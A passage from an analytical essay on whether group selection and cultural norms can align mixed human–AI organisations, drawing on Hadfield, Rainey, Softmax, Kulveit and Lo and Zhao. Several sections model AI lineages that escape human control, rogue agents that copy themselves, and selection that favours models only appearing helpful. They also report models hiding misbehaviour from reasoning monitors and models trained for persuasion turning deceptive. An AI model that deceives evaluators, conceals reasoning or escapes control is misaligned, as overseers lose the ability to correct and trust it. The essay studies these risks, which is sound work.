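The agents in these experiments mostly received their rules in writing. An agent that joins an existing firm also has to deal with unwritten norms. In *Alignment is social* (2025), the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues that alignment should mean handling such norms.

Most current methods train a model to match preferences collected from people or principles written in a document. Hadfield objects that people's judgments aren't ready-made. Groups arrive at a shared view of what is acceptable through conversation, custom, courts and other institutions, and they keep revising it. A trained model may reflect only what people thought when the data was collected. A constitution is of little use without an agreed way to settle what its general terms mean.

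She wants AI systems to have normative competence, a general ability to work out what a community approves of and to keep up as that changes. Her example is a worker paid a dollar for every box carried across a room. The contract doesn't mention vases, but if one appears in the way, the worker walks around it, because breaking it could lead to a damages claim, dismissal or a bad reputation. A robot trained only to move boxes may knock the vase over.

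Hadfield thinks a newcomer should pay particular attention to what people punish and whose judgment they follow when they do. People punish partly because they expect trouble if they don't, so watching punishment also shows who sustains a norm. Her group is testing whether AI agents that focus on these things learn a community's rules better, including "silly rules" that have no direct benefit. She reports no results from these tests in the talk, so for now the case for this approach rests mainly on her account of human societies.

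Her argument explains why a fixed list of rules won't be enough for mixed groups. But an agent can know what a group punishes without supporting the norm. An agent that can predict the watcher's reaction to a bulk request before noon can also predict when the watcher won't notice, so good monitoring matters more when agents are competent. An audience member worried that institutions could drift away from human interests once AI agents help to run them. Hadfield replied that AI systems can follow human institutions without taking part in making them, and she proposes citizen juries to judge AI behaviour. In the firm, the agents would obey the noon rule and only the employees would vote on it.

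Hadfield also says that cultural group selection favoured institutions that were stable enough to rely on and flexible enough to change. This is her account of human history, and she doesn't test it in her proposals for AI.

### Would selection keep the rules?

Harré offers an equation for competition between sets of rules. If *r* is the share of firms that use a given set, *V* its value to a firm and *V̄* the average value across all firms, then

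d*r*/d*t* = *r*(*V* − *V̄*)

The value *V* is the benefit of the behaviour that the rules produce, minus the cost of monitoring, enforcing and updating them. In the firm, the noon rule works if the penalty exceeds 0.5. It spreads among firms only if it also costs less than 1 per member, the amount it adds to each member's payoff. A rule that cost 1.2 per member would die out even if it secured perfect restraint.

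Harré doesn't simulate this process. The equation assumes that everyone in a firm upholds the same rules, so all the variation lies between firms, and it leaves out members who would rather let others do the enforcing. His case studies are also weak evidence of selection. He describes how an automated scheduler at Amazon gave workers shifts less than eight hours apart, which led to absences and protests until the company abandoned it. He counts this as selection against rules that violate Ostrom's principles, but it looks at least as much like workers using their bargaining power.

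The most direct test comes from a model without AI. Zandee, Waring and Ringsmuth (2026), in *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism*, simulated 500 agents on a grid where a resource grows back. Agents harvest with or without restraint. They also differ in whom they keep off their territory, whom they share the resource with, and whether they monitor others' harvesting and exclude those who take too much. Colour markers show which agents belong together. Offspring inherit all these traits, with occasional mutations, and agents sometimes copy a neighbour that has grown larger, so the rules can spread or disappear.

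When each patch of the grid had its own stock of the resource, 98% of populations survived to the end of the simulation, but every population died out when all agents drew on one global stock. With local stocks, most agents came to harvest with restraint, defend a common boundary, share access within their group and monitor each other, in line with three of Ostrom's principles.

Zandee and colleagues used the Price equation to separate the two levels of selection. With local stocks, during the first half of the simulation, the between-group term favoured restraint in 96% of the time intervals, while the within-group term favoured it in only 12%. The example of the fast typists showed that a positive between-group term alone proves little, but both terms were positive in that example. Restraint, by contrast, mostly lost ground within groups and gained it between them, as the first premise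 describes. For monitoring and shared access, selection within groups was weak, so it opposed these rules less than it opposed restraint.

With a global stock, both terms were mostly negative. A restrained group left more for everybody, including its competitors, so it gained no advantage from its restraint.

This is good evidence that selection can build and maintain a working set of rules, at least among simple agents that can't plan, bargain or disguise what they do. But the process was harsh. With local stocks, groups that overharvested exhausted their surroundings and died out, so total population mass fell by about 60% between its early peak and step 100.

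A firm that holds back keeps the benefit if the data service limits each customer separately, and other firms then have a reason to copy its noon rule. If all customers share one limit, much of the benefit goes to the firm's competitors. Asking the data service for a separate quota may therefore help the rule spread more than any improvement to the rule itself.

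## Binding humans and AI into one unit with a shared fate

A separate quota lets a firm keep the benefit of its restraint, but a member who grabs still does better than colleagues who hold back. The firm could remove that advantage by pooling what its four members earn and dividing it equally. In the opening section's example, the total is 8 if everyone holds back and 7 if one member grabs, so one grabber lowers everybody's share from 2 to 1.75. A member who would have gained 0.5 by grabbing now loses 0.25. (In a group of 64 the loss would be only 0.016, so the incentive points the right way but is weak.)

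When members of a group pool their payoffs, they all do equally well, so the within-group term of the Price equation is zero. Any difference between the groups is then enough for cooperation to spread, as with the fine on defectors in the previous section.

Humans and AI share a fate when each member can succeed only if the whole does, which is the strongest form of the fourth premise. This is hard to arrange in a firm, because an employee who did well at the firm's expense can take a better job elsewhere, and an operator can copy a successful AI agent into another company. Living things have solved this problem several times, and some biologists think that humans and AI could solve it together.

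### How cells came to share a fate

In a major evolutionary transition in individuality, units that used to reproduce on their own become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. Cooperation alone isn't enough because, according to *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, selection has to act mainly on the larger unit and the parts have to lose the ability to reproduce independently.

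The complex cells of animals, plants and fungi descend from two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium. Their association was probably loose at first, and Rainey thinks a long period of conflict followed before the bacterium ended up inside the archaeon. From then on, the bacterium could leave descendants only if its host did. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes.

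Mitochondria still multiply inside the cell, so they can compete with each other. If offspring inherited them from both parents, the faster-multiplying line could spread even if it produced less energy. Most animals inherit them only from the mother, so the mitochondria in a cell are nearly identical and competition among them has little effect. But because only daughters pass them on, selection does little to remove a mitochondrial mutation that harms only sons.

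An animal's body binds related cells into one unit. It grows from a single cell, so nearly all genetic variation lies between bodies rather than among the cells within one, and a liver cell's genes reach the next generation only through eggs or sperm. The body also controls how often its cells divide. *The first major transition* (2026) notes that such controls suppress selection among the parts without eliminating it, and that cancer can result when the controls fail.

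Most cancers die with the body, which prevents them from adapting over many generations. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes exceptions in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, where tumour cells pass from one animal to another. These cells have become long-lived lineages that no longer share the fate of the body they came from.

People can also impose a shared fate from outside. In an experiment Rainey reported in 2023, researchers filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria, which differed only in a fluorescent protein. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of the wells, took two samples of about 100 cells from each, and used them to start 60 new wells. Green cells grew slightly faster. When the researchers chose wells at random, green had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the wells with the most even mixture, both colours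 survived.

The experiment supports the fourth premise, since the rule for copying communities was enough to overcome an advantage within them. But nothing else kept the bacteria balanced. Based on mathematical models, Rainey expects that partners under continued selection would evolve interactions that maintain the balance without an experimenter. Until such interactions evolve, the partners share a fate only while someone enforces the rule.

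### An individual made of humans and AI

Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) whether people and AI might go through such a transition. They imagine an AI system that extends across the world's networks, advises people and learns from them. It doesn't reproduce, but it changes its own code in response to feedback, and economic competition favours its ability to coordinate people. In the extreme case, Rainey and Hochberg suggest, the AI would serve as the information centre, much like a nucleus, while humans supplied reproduction, energy and bodies.

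According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, early signs of a transition include people's growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions, and AI's influence on careers and the choice of partners. These are signs of dependence, but a transition also involves inheritance. People depend on electricity, for example, but don't pass a particular power supply on to their children.

Rainey and Hochberg admit that the comparison with the complex cell is imperfect. The archaeon and the bacterium each had their own line of descent before they joined, whereas humans made AI. In that respect AI is more like agriculture or language, which also changed how humans evolved.

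Rainey (2026) develops this disanalogy into a theory. In what Rainey calls an autogenic transition, something a lineage produces becomes a dependable part of what parents pass on to offspring, and selection begins to act on the combination. Most things that lineages produce never reach that stage. Tools and language have changed human evolution without becoming parts of a new individual, and transmissible cancers became individuals at their hosts' expense. Experiments with microbes are more hopeful, because mutant cells that exploited simple groups became the groups' means of reproduction, rather like eggs or sperm.

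He distinguishes three routes for humans and AI:

| Route | How the AI persists | Whether the human–AI unit reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| AI as infrastructure | Developers retrain and update a lasting system | No, only the people do |
| AI as a partner | AI systems form their own evolving lineages | Yes, if the partners come to reproduce together |
| AI as an inheritance | Children receive AI systems derived from their parents' | Yes |

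The scenario from 2025 belongs in the top row, and Rainey now places it largely outside full individuality because the combination has no offspring. Another problem with a single worldwide system is that it would have no rivals, so there would be no selection between units.

### What would count as reproduction

For a human–AI unit to reproduce, new units have to resemble the ones they came from more than they resemble others. Rainey's simplest example is a law requiring everyone to carry an AI device and have its contents copied onto their children's devices. The AI doesn't have to be inherited through genes. Parents already hand down phones with their apps and data, so the law would make an existing habit universal and reliable.

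This would be far too slow a way to engineer cooperation. A helpful kind of human–AI pair with the same advantage as the norm in the New Guinea calculation would need 600 years to grow from 10% to 90% of all pairs. A supplier that replaced its model every six months would go through 1,200 versions in that time. Children might inherit their parents' data and settings, but the underlying model would be whichever one the supplier was selling at the time.

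Easy copying is an even bigger obstacle to a shared fate. Software can leave a struggling host for a better one, which a mitochondrion can't do. If a family's AI can spread to a million other households, its success no longer depends on that family having children. Exact copying helps good norms spread, but a shared fate would require someone to forbid most of it.

Rainey's example of businesses is closer to the proposal. Businesses compete, but they don't usually reproduce in the evolutionary sense. Suppose a firm stores its routines, knowledge, and methods for training and making decisions in a portable AI system. Someone could copy that system into a new office, where it would recruit people and build an organisation much like the original. Competition could then favour the combinations of business and AI that most reliably produce successful copies of themselves. A franchise already passes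 on some of this through its manual, and a system that also hires and trains the staff would pass on much more.

But such a business would be bound much less closely to its staff than to its AI, since the staff wouldn't share in its reproduction. A liver cell has a stake in the body's offspring because they carry its genes. The new office would get the old one's AI system but recruit new people, and perhaps nothing would pass from the old employees except what the system recorded about their work. Rainey expects these businesses to select, train and keep people to the extent that they comply with the AI's routines.

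Norms can spread between groups without binding humans and AI into one unit with a shared fate. Rainey considers it inconceivable that human groups will become units of selection in their own right without draconian rules imposed from outside, because selection on individuals so strongly favours defecting from norms that put them at a disadvantage. But he accepts that selection can act on the properties of societies and produce adaptations that benefit the group. The proposal can rely on that weaker process, as when one firm copies another's noon rule.

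### Softmax and organic alignment

Softmax, which Emmett Shear founded in San Francisco with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin, hopes that AI agents can learn to form wholes of this kind. It calls this organic alignment, by analogy with the body. Liver cells and muscle cells do different things, but Softmax says that they share the deeper goal of keeping the organism healthy and together become a single self.

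Softmax contrasts organic alignment with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI system obeys a person or a set of rules. Obedience fails when the person or the rules are wrong, and Softmax expects this to happen more often as the AI becomes smarter than whoever directs it. An organically aligned agent would keep learning its role from the other members of its group, so greater intelligence should make it better at staying aligned.

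Softmax plans to start with small groups of agents in simple game-like worlds, where they learn by trial and error among other learners. If a group becomes well aligned, the company will treat it as a single, larger agent and train it alongside others like it. It wants to repeat this at larger and larger scales until the agents can organically align with people.

The comparison with cells leaves out much of why cells in a body cooperate. They do so largely because they are nearly identical genetically and can pass on their genes only by helping the body reproduce. An AI agent that learns to cooperate in a game may still have something to gain outside that game. The complex cell is a better precedent for unrelated partners such as humans and AI, but its nucleus controls the mitochondria, which looks a lot like the hierarchy that Softmax wants to avoid.

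Softmax has so far published little evidence that its approach works. Its *Media* includes a technical talk from July 2025 on using these simulations to evolve cooperation, but *Writing*, its list of essays and research, contains no experimental paper on them. The list does include two October 2026 essays by Bloomin and Shear. *Origins of Trust* starts from the idea that every alignment plan ends with AI systems people trust, and contrasts two theories of where that trust comes from. *The Field of AI Alignment* surveys the main approaches, including what each assumes and where it is weakest.

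The work on the list that comes closest to an experiment is *Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026), which compares language models' answers to a popular poll. In the poll, everyone privately presses one of two buttons. If more than half press blue, everybody survives; otherwise, only those who pressed red do. Claude, ChatGPT and Grok answered in line with their reputations. Agarwal also compared models from the same family at different levels of reasoning effort, but didn't consider the results conclusive. A model's answer to one hypothetical question is weak evidence of whether it would stay loyal to a group over time.

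By October 2026 Softmax was also running leagues of multiplayer games for people and their coding agents, reasoning that agents learn social skills better among others than from single-player problems. These leagues will select for cooperation within teams if they rank whole teams, but ranking each agent separately would reward whatever helps an agent beat its own teammates.

### Cancers, coups and parasites

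Shear says that failures of organic alignment look like cancer and failures of hierarchical alignment look like coups. In a firm where one AI system directs all the others, whoever captures that system controls everything. In an organically aligned firm, the typical failure would be a single agent that starts to put its own growth first. Shear counts an AI that tries to take over the world as cancerous. He concedes that every member of an organic group has to align itself continually, and that any step can go wrong.

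A cancer starts in a single cell, so the rest of the body has a chance to react while it is still small. A group has this chance only if its members fail one at a time, but a flawed update to a shared model changes every agent that runs it on the same day.

Critics have asked what happens if attacking the group is easier than defending it. Shear answers that a body needs both cells that mostly try to stay aligned and an immune system for those that don't. This makes the defence part of the plan, but it doesn't show that the defence would win. Suppose each rogue agent turns into *R* rogue agents per day and the group then removes a share *d* of them. Their number keeps growing if

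*R*(1 − *d*) > 1

If rogue agents double every day, the group has to remove at least half of them each day to stop the growth. If each becomes 100 in a day, the group has to remove 99%. Better-behaved members make the first rogue agent less likely, but they don't change this threshold. Rogue agents that can copy themselves to other firms are harder to stop because, like a transmissible cancer, they can outlive the group they damaged.

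Another objection is that AI agents might come to care about the whole and regard people as parasites on it. Softmax's published material doesn't seem to address this. A different criticism is that Softmax's method can't produce AI that follows a precise specification. The reply from Softmax's side was that no fixed specification will keep a very powerful AI safe, so safety requires an AI that sees itself as part of human civilisation and chooses to care about it. Such an AI wouldn't regard people as parasites, but the reply doesn't explain why training would produce one. A game in which only AI agents depend on one another gives them no reason to include people in "we".

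Biology offers people limited reassurance. The cell kept its mitochondria because it needed their energy, and Hendrycks's doubt about how long people will contribute to a mixed group still applies when the group shares a fate. Having created AI wouldn't protect people either, because, as Rainey points out, selection acting on the whole unit doesn't depend on where its parts came from. AI, rather than people, could be the part that controls reproduction and the flow of information.

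### When a group becomes an agent

Even a successful transition might be unwelcome, because in every known case the parts lost much of their independence. Rainey and Hochberg reply that the change need not be undesirable, since earlier transitions produced more stable and complex forms of life. But that benefits the whole, and people, unlike mitochondria, have plans of their own that the whole could frustrate. They seem to recognise the problem, because according to the Santa Fe Institute they also want societies to steer the process so that humans keep their agency. Rainey says that a human society organised like a beehive, with one reproductive line and everyone else in its service, would be "truly horrific". He also worries that governments or religious groups could tamper with the AI that children inherit.

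How much independence people would lose depends on what kind of whole they join. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit studies what he calls hierarchical agency, in which agents make up a larger agent, as departments make up a corporation. In a published conversation with the AI model Claude, he says he has no satisfactory account of when a collection of agents is itself an agent. As a practical test, he asks whether treating the collection as though it had beliefs and goals helps to predict its behaviour. This works for a corporation, which may have a strategy and a view of its market, but works badly for a crowd in a shopping centre, where the individuals explain nearly everything.

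Kulveit's test and the biologists' test can give different answers. The communities of red and green bacteria reproduced as units, but treating them as having goals would not help anyone predict what they do. An ordinary corporation acts like an agent but has no offspring. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that a combination of humans and AI with some properties of an evolutionary individual would need further organisation to become a single mind. The firm with the noon rule may pass neither test. Its four members cooperate over one data service, but each can still leave, work for someone else or argue for a different rule.

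The difference matters because a larger agent can have goals concerning its own members. A corporation, for example, may want its employees to be more loyal, and it can gain agency at their expense. Kulveit thinks AI safety lacks a mathematical theory that can describe such conflicts. The theory would have to represent both the whole and its parts as agents with beliefs and goals. Models of voting fall short because their inputs are agents but their output is a contract or decision. Ideally, he would like the theory to express what it means for the larger agent to be kind to the smaller ones. Without such a theory, designers can measure whether a mixed group performs well, but they have no general way to tell whether it does so by weakening its members' ability to act for themselves.

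A firm could still tie its AI agents' fate to the group's while leaving its employees free to quit. It could keep, copy or drop each team of agents as a whole, as the evolutionary search in *AgentBreeder* did with its scaffolds, so that no agent could spread by outdoing its teammates. The score used to choose which teams to copy would have to include how the employees fare, or teams that got results by driving people out would spread as readily as any others.

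## Whether a group's success benefits the people in it

The fifth premise, that what succeeds at group level is good for people, depends on what counts as success. A group's fitness is how long it lasts, how fast it grows or how often others copy it. Its output is what it produces. The welfare of its human members is how well their lives go, including their pay, health, security and say in decisions. A group can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

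Klarna, a Swedish company that offers shoppers short-term credit, had 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022, according to Banking Dive. By November 2025 it had 2,907, mostly because it didn't replace people who left, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Klarna Credits AI for Higher Salaries, Dwindling Workforce* (2025). The company gives AI part of the credit. Its revenue grew by 108% over roughly the same period while its operating costs stayed flat, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay*. Average pay rose by almost 60%, so the people who stayed did well. But with 47% fewer employees, Klarna's total pay must have fallen by about 16%. A measure of success based on the average employee would show only the gain, because it leaves out the lost jobs.

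Even Klarna's fitness depends on the measure. Its quarterly revenue had reached $1.01 billion by November 2026, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Klarna wächst rasant* (2026), but Fortune (2026) reported in February that its share price had fallen about 59% since it went public the previous September. Whether a competitor would imitate Klarna therefore depends on whether it judges success by growth or by share price.

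Klarna may also be unusual. *New report claims companies which embrace AI also add more workers (eventually)* (Hale, 2026) describes a report in which companies that used AI intensively increased employment by around 10% in their first two years of using it. A firm that needs fewer people per task can still need more people overall if it grows enough, but selection doesn't ensure that it will.

### Why societies needed willing people

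For most of history, a society could hardly succeed if its people were too sick or too resentful to work and fight. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this dependence on people kept societies roughly aligned with human interests. They call a system aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want. Some norms, such as ways of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others harm people and spread by exploiting their weaknesses or forcing them to take part. But norms that badly damaged a society tended to disappear when that society lost out to its competitors, so competition limited how harmful a norm could become.

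Economies and states depended on people in the same way. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumers, most of whom live on wages, account for about 70% of spending, so producers have reason to make what people want. States needed taxpayers, educated workers and motivated soldiers, which encouraged them to build schools and extend political rights, and even dictators needed police officers who would follow orders.

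AI weakens this restraint as it takes over work from people. A state funded by taxes on AI companies loses little if its citizens are badly educated. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to those funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Likewise, an ideology that AI systems write, spread and act on could keep spreading even while it ruined the people around it.

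This can happen without anyone intending it, because firms and states that hand work to AI can outcompete those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues quote a conclusion from research on competition between states: "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". The shift can also begin early. In the model in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), it can be optimal to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful, because wages are going to fall.

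The historical part of this argument only modestly supports premise 5. Competition removed norms that made a society lose, but a society can exploit many of its people and still win. Kulveit and colleagues quote research on states which suggests that inventions that seem beneficial can lower well-being by making unequal states more competitive.

The forecast depends on AI eventually replacing people in nearly all kinds of work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and similar ones for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. An interruption would give institutions time to adapt, but the incentive to replace people would remain. Redistribution also has a weakness, because people who no longer earn wages would depend for support on a state that no longer relies on them.

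### Helping people as insurance

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model to work out how much AI would have to depend on people for selection to favour helping them. In the model, AI lineages compete to grow. Each lineage consists of many instances, and an instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard AI model. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year.

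An instance that acts in the aligned way spends a share *c* of its resources on a service to people, such as public-health work. An instance that acts in the self-directed way spends all its resources on copying itself. A lineage passes on its aligned share *f*, the probability that any given instance in it acts in the aligned way.

In each generation there is a probability *p* of a shared failure that hits every instance at once, such as a flaw in the models' weights, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown. Instances then need repairs or new resources to leave copies in the next generation. People restore an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. At *s* = 1 they restore every aligned instance and no self-directed ones, and at *s* = 0.5 they are equally likely to restore either kind.

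Let *H* be the number of copies that an instance leaves after a failure if people restore it, and *A* the number that it leaves through its lineage's own ability to recover. In normal times a self-directed instance leaves *m* copies and an aligned one *m*(1 − *c*). The lineage's long-run growth rate is then

*p* log(*A* + (1 − *s*)*H* + (2*s* − 1)*Hf*) + (1 − *p*) log(*m*(1 − *cf*))

The first part is growth after a failure, which rises with the aligned share if people help accurately. The second is growth in normal times, which falls as the aligned share rises. The logarithms account for compounding, which means one near-extinction can cancel out many good generations. The lineage with the highest growth rate eventually outnumbers the others.

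Suppose there is a 2% chance of a failure in each generation, helping people takes 10% of an instance's resources, people never make mistakes, and AI can't recover on its own. A lineage that never helps people dies out at the first failure. One that always helps survives, but grows 10% more slowly in normal times. The best share of aligned instances is 20%, and a lineage with that share outgrows a fully aligned one by about 5% per generation. Alignment protects a lineage against failures, but selection favours only as much of it as the risk justifies.

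### The thresholds

In general, the aligned share that selection favours is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)(*A*/*H*)/(2*s* − 1)

with anything below 0 counting as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts for people's mistakes, which give self-directed instances some protection for free. The third subtracts for the lineage's ability to recover without people. With the same 2% and 10% as before, the formula gives these shares:

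| How accurately people help (*s*) | AI can't recover alone | AI's own capacity is a tenth of people's (*A*/*H* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |

Selection favours some alignment only if accuracy is above

((1 − *p*)*c*(1 + *A*/*H*) + *p*) / ((1 − *p*)*c* + 2*p*)

which is 85.5% here when AI can't recover alone. For a given accuracy, *A*/*H* also has to stay below

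(2*s* − 1)*p* / ((1 − *p*)*c*) − (1 − *s*)

This limit is about 0.20 with perfect accuracy, so alignment would disappear once AI could do a fifth as much restoration as people can, long before it became fully independent.

Better technology can push AI past that limit. With perfect accuracy, a lineage that spends 1% of its resources on helping people gets back a tenth of *H* after a failure. As soon as 1% spent on its own backup systems gets back more than that, selection favours the backup systems and no help for people at all. Growth in the number of instances can have the same effect if they have to share a fixed amount of human help. If *A*/*H* starts at 0.05 and the AI population grows slightly more than fourfold, the ratio passes 0.20 even though AI has become no better at recovering. (A software patch avoids this problem, because it can repair every copy at once.)

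These figures assume that instances of a lineage act independently, so that some help people while others don't. But copies of one model with similar instructions may well all act alike, and Lo and Zhao show that selection then favours either full alignment or none. Full alignment would benefit people more than a mix, but the conditions for it are far stricter. In the example, it would require an accuracy of at least 99.4%, or, with perfect accuracy, an *A*/*H* of no more than about 0.006.

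### Why general gratitude isn't enough

If people restore AI systems at random, the aligned share falls to zero, however much the systems need people. Suppose one lineage uses 10% of its resources on public-health work that keeps more engineers alive and well. If the engineers repair every lineage's machines, its competitors get the same benefit without contributing. Restraint failed for the same reason in the simulations by Zandee and colleagues when all groups drew on one global stock.

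AI lineages differ here from the human societies that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A society with healthy workers keeps most of the benefit, so competition between societies can favor those that look after their workers. When firms all over the world use the same model, its supporters won't necessarily be better off than its competitors' supporters.

People don't always reward what helps them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI model Claude for signs that it could distort users' beliefs, make value judgements for them or lead them to act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations showed severe signs. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs were rated positively more often than usual. Some users regretted sending personal messages that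 the AI had drafted.

Lo and Zhao assume that *s* is never below 0.5. It may be lower for conversations like these, and people's rewards would then favour the wrong behaviour. The evidence isn't conclusive, since few users rate conversations and some may really want an AI to decide for them.

Competition for an audience can also reward deception. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

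### Who does the checking

Finding out which AI systems deserve help takes time and money, but everyone benefits from the alignment that results. In Lo and Zhao's model, some people check which systems deserve help before giving it, while others help at random. If both kinds benefit equally, the checkers have fewer descendants and eventually disappear, and so does alignment. This is second-order free riding again, this time by people.

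Checking can survive if the checkers keep enough of the benefit for themselves, but only once there are enough of them. In the example with 2% failures and a 10% cost, more than 71% of people would have to check, and never be wrong, before selection favoured any alignment, so a lone checker achieves nothing.

The model is probably too pessimistic here, because it treats checking as something people inherit and can't change. A firm can teach it in a week or pay somebody to do it. But the basic problem remains, because careful evaluation may benefit firms that don't pay for it.

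### Too little alignment to survive on

Some alignment may not be enough. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned acts make the human population grow and self-directed acts make it shrink, and that both effects become stronger as AI becomes more common relative to people. If those effects can grow without limit, people need an aligned share of at least

harm / (benefit + harm)

where the two quantities are the effects of a self-directed and an aligned act. If they are equal, the required share is 50%. In the example, selection favours at most 20%, which would be enough only if an aligned act did more than four times as much good as a self-directed act did harm.

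If AI falls short of the required share and can outgrow people without their help, the human population in the model declines towards zero. The outcome can depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from one starting point, where alignment was too low but would increase if the human population grew. The runs differed only in when failures happened, and people reached safety within ten human generations in 52% of them. AI spread slowly enough for alignment to catch up in a run with five failures in the first human generation, but not in a run with one.

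An AI population that can't recover on its own is less dangerous. As people decline, they can restore fewer AI instances, so the AI population collapses before it can eliminate people. In the model, this protects people from extinction but not from repeated declines.

Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 random combinations of values, assuming that AI couldn't recover alone and that people helped only after failures. Selection favoured enough alignment in 2.4% of the combinations. Lo and Zhao warn that this figure isn't a probability, because nobody knows the real values. The share rose to 36.4% when, in normal times, people also gave a steady reward equal to 20% of what a self-directed instance normally produces.

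### Penalties that favour appearances

People can also penalise self-directed AI systems, for example by denying them computing power. Suppose evaluators misjudge one instance in ten. Helping people lowers an instance's growth by 10%, merely appearing helpful lowers it by 15%, and escaping human control lowers it by 20%. If evaluators judge an instance self-directed, a penalty reduces the number of copies it leaves. The table leaves out shared failures and shows growth relative to a self-directed instance with no penalty.

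| Penalty | Self-directed | Really helps | Only appears to help | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

Real help beats pretending to help only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A weaker penalty doesn't outweigh what an instance loses by helping. A stronger one does so much harm to helpful instances that evaluators misjudge that pretending becomes safer. Pretending can spread without any AI system planning it, because selection leaves more copies of whatever passes the evaluation. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping.

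Better evaluation helps more than harsher penalties. If evaluators misjudged only one instance in twenty, even the maximum penalty would favour real help in this example. But if appearing helpful is ever easier than being helpful, no penalty of any size would favour real help.

### What the model leaves out

The human side of the model consists of population growth, which measures fitness and can differ from welfare as much as Klarna's revenue can. Kulveit and colleagues imagine people living like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. Farmed cattle are very numerous, so such a future could count as a success in a model that measures population.

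The model also contains no mixed human–AI groups. AI lineages compete with one another and people respond, but no firm or society competes as a whole. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they leave out the organisations that develop and deploy AI. This omission matters because developers, rather than the people an AI has helped, do most of the repairs after an outage, and they may restore whichever system earns them the most.

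The AI systems in the model also don't plan ahead, as more capable ones might. The failure rate is especially hard to estimate because the model requires failures so severe that only restored instances survive, and nobody has a record of such events. The thresholds are best read as showing which factors matter and the direction of their effects.

### What an overlay would have to add

A cultural overlay could supply the accurate, targeted and lasting reward that selection by itself doesn't. In the firm with the noon rule, the operators already decide which agents' instructions to reuse. They could give extra copies or computing time to agents whose work had helped the employees, in normal weeks as well as after a breakdown. Lo and Zhao's model shows why a steady reward is so useful. Selection favours full alignment if

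(2*s* − 1) × reward ≥ *c*

where the reward is a share of an instance's normal yield. This has the form of Hamilton's rule, with accuracy in the role of relatedness. If helping costs 10%, a reward of about 11% is enough at 95% accuracy. At 60% accuracy it would have to be 50%, and at 50% no reward would work.

An accurate evaluation shouldn't rely on quick ratings, given what Sharma and colleagues found. The firm could ask employees and people whose jobs it had cut, some months later, whether an agent's work had helped them. It could pay someone to run the evaluation, so that no employee has to do it for everyone else. The reward would also have to go only to the agents that helped, since a bonus for all agents would bring back the problem of shared benefits.

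The reward also has to last. Suppose helping puts AI systems at a 5% disadvantage in each generation, and people stop rewarding it and restore systems at random. Within 50 AI generations, the ratio of fully aligned lineages to self-directed ones would fall to about 8% of its starting value. The decline can be slow enough to go unnoticed. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, the aligned share of AI populations still averaged at least 87% over the first 50 generations after controls ended, although selection was moving it towards 20%. Agents that learn or test variants of themselves would probably reach that level sooner, judging by Lo and Zhao's comparison of three modes of adaptation.

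People would need to stay able to judge and repair AI without its help. Lo and Zhao find that selection preserves this independence only in proportion to how often AI fails. If independence carries a 30% penalty and the chance of a serious AI failure in a human generation is 3%, selection favours only a tenth of people staying independent. A firm might have to pay for regular practice that seems a waste of time in any year without a breakdown.

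All this costs money that a competitor could save. The noon rule paid for itself by making the whole firm more productive, but a rule that protects employees from replacement may not. If it doesn't pay for itself, competition between firms will work against it unless customers, employees or the law make the other firms bear the same cost.

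## Harm from rivalry between groups and from failures too large to learn from

People outside a group have even less protection than its own members. Selection between groups favors groups that do better than their rivals, and a group can gain that advantage by helping itself or by harming its rivals.

For example, suppose that cooperators in the two groups of 100, with 80% and 20% cooperators, lose as much fitness as before, but to attack the other group instead of helping their own. Fitness is then 10, minus 5 times the share of cooperators in the other group, minus 1 for anyone who cooperates. The groups' mean fitnesses are 8.2 and 5.8, as far apart as before, so the between-group term is still 0.36. The within-group term is still −0.16 because cooperators lose the same amount of fitness. But average fitness is 7 instead of 12, so the share of cooperators rises faster, from 50% to 52.9%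 instead of 51.7%. The two groups leave 1,400 successors, compared with 2,400 when cooperators helped their own group.

When a group has many rivals, weakening one of them also helps the rest, which contributed nothing. Hostility therefore benefits a group most when it has few rivals, as the developers of the most advanced AI models do.

### Altruism and hostility together

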